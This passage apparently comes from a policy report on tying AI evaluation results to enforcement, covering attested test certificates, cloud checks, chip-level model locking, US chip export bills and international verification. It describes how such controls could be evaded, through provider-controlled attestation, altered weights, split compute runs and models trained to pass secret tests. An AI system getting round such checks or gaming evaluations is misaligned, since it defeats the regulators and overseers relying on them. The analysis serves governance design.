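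Monitoring after release is mainly meant to catch the two dangerous models that passed. The authority would need incident reports, repeated tests and the power to impose a new stop if either revealed a serious problem.

### Certificates and secure hardware

Some of these steps could become technical barriers. An evaluator could issue a signed certificate giving the model's hash, the test, the result and an expiry date. Before running a model, a server would compute the model's hash and check for a valid certificate. Changing even one number in the weights changes the hash, so Fennmark couldn't use the certificate for another model.

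Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which software the sealed area has loaded, a process called *attestation*. The prototype works in three steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator check the chip's statement, then send in the weights and the test in encrypted form. Neither sees the other's secrets, which also makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.
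2. The sealed area runs the test, signs a record that binds the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.
3. When a customer uses the model, another sealed area compares the model's hash with the log, refuses to run a different model, and attaches proof to each answer.

Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They had to compress the model to fit it in the sealed area, where it answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the sealed area, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches their prices for an ordinary processor without the sealed area. They expect suitable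 graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, but these chips could not yet be linked to secure a model too large for one of them.

The prototype won't run the wrong model, but it would run the right model even with a very poor score, leaving the customer to read the score. An engineer could add a rule that rejects any score over the threshold, which would make the certificate a release gate. Everyone would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the rule.

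*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a way to protect the rule. When a public agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of the approved hashes and puts the list in a public log, and an independent verifier checks the running system against it. If regulators used this for Fennmark, a threshold set on day nine would be publicly logged with that date. The verifier must be independent because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. The same paper found that the labels providers use to identify their models are unreliable, since different models sometimes shared a label.

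Outsiders can also check a model without the provider's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes asking a service many short questions, recording how often it gives each one-token answer, and comparing those frequencies with those from a trusted copy of the model. The checker accepts the provider's claim about which model it is serving if the average difference is below a chosen limit. A lower limit catches more substitutions but rejects more honest providers. The test may also miss a weakened filter, because a filter for attack requests might not change harmless one-word answers.

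### Checks by cloud companies

If Fennmark rents its servers, a law could forbid the cloud company to run a large model without a valid certificate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, based mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen have some commercial version in production; these include customer identification, access controls and the means to suspend a deployment. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

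Providers now use these controls to enforce their own rules. Ansari classes their reports of capability tests as descriptive, without independent or cryptographic proof, so someone would still have to build the certificate check. None of the four providers offered attestation to API customers, although the hardware is commercially available. Ansari estimates that integration would take two or three years and attributes the lack of attestation more to product decisions than to missing technology.

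Cloud checks also depend on the cloud company being independent of the developer. But Google both develops models and runs a cloud, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. If Fennmark owned its servers, it would be checking its own certificate.

### The intervention points in "Building the Pause Button"

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose intervening earlier, at the chips. Their "pause button" consists of technical limits inside the hardware, tracing of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export. Most of these measures would prevent a large training run but would not affect a finished model. The exception is *model locking*, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body holds the key. Fennmark could train and test its model but couldn't release it publicly until that body was satisfied with the evaluation.

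The table compares the chip proposals with the other links. The time estimates come from Ansari and from Al Ramiah and colleagues. The entry on zero-knowledge proofs also draws on *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026). A zero-knowledge proof would show which model produced an answer without revealing the model.

| Link | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls and off-switches | In commercial use | The provider decides when to use them |
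| Certificate from a test in secure hardware | Prototype with a small model | Slow, and dependent on the chip maker |
| Attestation for models served through an API | Hardware on sale; two to three years to integrate | A provider in control of the whole system can cheat |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Works for small image models; perhaps five to ten years | Too costly for large language models |
| Offline licensing: chips stop after a set amount of computing unless someone renews the licence | Proposal; within a year | Easy to tamper with if it relies on firmware |
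| Fixed sets: chips can connect only in limited groups | Proposal; under a year | Newer training methods need far less communication between chips |
| Tamper-proof computing caps | Proposal; several years | A developer could split a run into smaller ones |
| Model locking | Proposal; one to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |

The links between evaluation results and enforcement that could be ready soonest are the easiest to get around. For the next few years, a binding result would therefore depend mostly on law, inspections and the controls that providers already operate.

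### Actors the links miss

Anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of a model's downloadable weights can run the model without a certificate. Ansari finds that controls on an outside platform can survive retraining. A cloud company could still refuse to run an uncertified copy if it worked from a list of approved hashes. A list of banned hashes would fail as soon as someone changed one number in the weights. For people with their own machines, the only effective control is one applied before the weights are published.

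**Developers abroad.** A certificate rule applies to foreign developers that rent domestic servers or want domestic customers. For other foreign developers, governments mostly try to control the supply of chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders in Washington cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, with added provisions on Chinese access to chips through data centres in other countries. The Match Act would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

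The third bill, the Chip Security Act, targets smuggling. In March, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require location tracking or remote shutdown (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In November, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) described a bill that would make chipmakers track their processors and report suspected diversion. Even under that version, officials would learn where a chip is, but not which model runs on it or how that model performed in a test.

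Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A state can pressure the cloud company, the chip maker and the evaluator, and it may exempt its own military. Any check on it would have to come from courts, legislators or other states.

A rule that applies when a model is sold never covers companies that use a model only internally, and model locking doesn't stop them either. The law could instead require a certificate before any use outside a test environment. An independent cloud company could enforce this even if no product is launched, but enforcing it on a developer with its own data centre would require inspectors or attested hardware.

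### What an international agreement would have to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use an example close to Fennmark's: states agree that powerful models may be widely deployed only after somebody has evaluated the risks and found them manageable. Each state would then have to check four things about the others:

- The models and outputs that a state declares came from the computing it says they came from.
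- The declared test results are true.
- The known data centres have no unexplained activity.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A certificate helps with the first two. The others matter because a state could submit a harmless model for testing and run a dangerous one elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside chips, and two on external devices that would intercept data between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. States could use these human layers with little preparation, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make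 substantial progress. In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for missing technology. The main obstacle then becomes political, because states would have to admit foreign inspectors.

The scheme covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It could detect a secret training run or a mass deployment, but probably not a small group running a stolen copy. Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking compliance with a rule from choosing a good rule. For example, inspectors could confirm that a model scored two in ten on a test even if the test revealed little about real attacks.

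The United States and China are far from such an agreement. In talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

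The new US-China dialogue is more modest than a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November 2026 meeting that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. It would be easier to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents than on one for releasing models, since neither side would have to hold back a model.

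### Is evaluation good enough to carry legal force?

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests can't reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. They prefer a limit on training compute, which is easier to measure, and would use broad evaluations to adjust it over time. Srivastava and Sah raise the problem of *calibration*. Two organisations may both report 95 per cent confidence that a system is safe, even though one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent. Few AI evaluators can show which kind they are. The 80 and 10 per cent in the example above are invented, and a regulator would struggle to find reliable equivalents for most real tests of dangerous abilities.

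These objections are strong against automatic bans but weaker against a provisional stop. In the example, the stop alone is worthwhile if the harm a dangerous model would do during the review is more than 9/8 of the harm from delaying a harmless one. Fairly poor evidence can meet that standard. A compute limit is also a cruder measure of danger than a direct test, because it applies to Fennmark's model in the same way whether the model succeeds in six attacks or none. Ansari adds that developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task, which training limits don't cover.

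Reviews would also produce the missing error rates. If an authority stopped 17 models and later confirmed 8 of the flags, people would know how much to trust the next one. Finding the two models it missed would still require monitoring, or deeper tests of some models that had passed. If results had legal force, companies would have a stronger reason to train their models to pass, so evaluators would have to keep their questions secret and replace them often.

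The objection that AI evaluation is too immature holds where no agreed test exists. A regulator can count successful attacks, but it can't yet run a test that shows whether AI has doubled the pace of research. It makes sense to set legally binding limits first for the dangers that evaluators can measure repeatedly, and to rely on reporting and expert judgement for the rest.

### Who controls the chokepoint?

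A system for stopping dangerous models can also stop a competitor's model or one that a government dislikes. June's order against Anthropic showed how quickly officials can use such a power without a published standard. A cloud company that checks certificates could delay models that compete with its own. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and are especially cautious about tools that also enforce.

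They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly mention splitting the key to a locked model among several holders. If each official wrongly stops a safe model 10 per cent of the time and fails to stop a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time, requiring two of three independent officials to agree reduces those error rates to 2.8 and 10.4 per cent. Officials who answer to the same president are hardly independent, so the votes would have to come from bodies that answer to different authorities, such as a regulator, a court and a technical institute.

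The design of the check also affects how much power it creates. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Checking a certificate when a server loads a model requires only the model's hash and the evaluator's signature, so the cloud company wouldn't have to read anything Fennmark's customers write.
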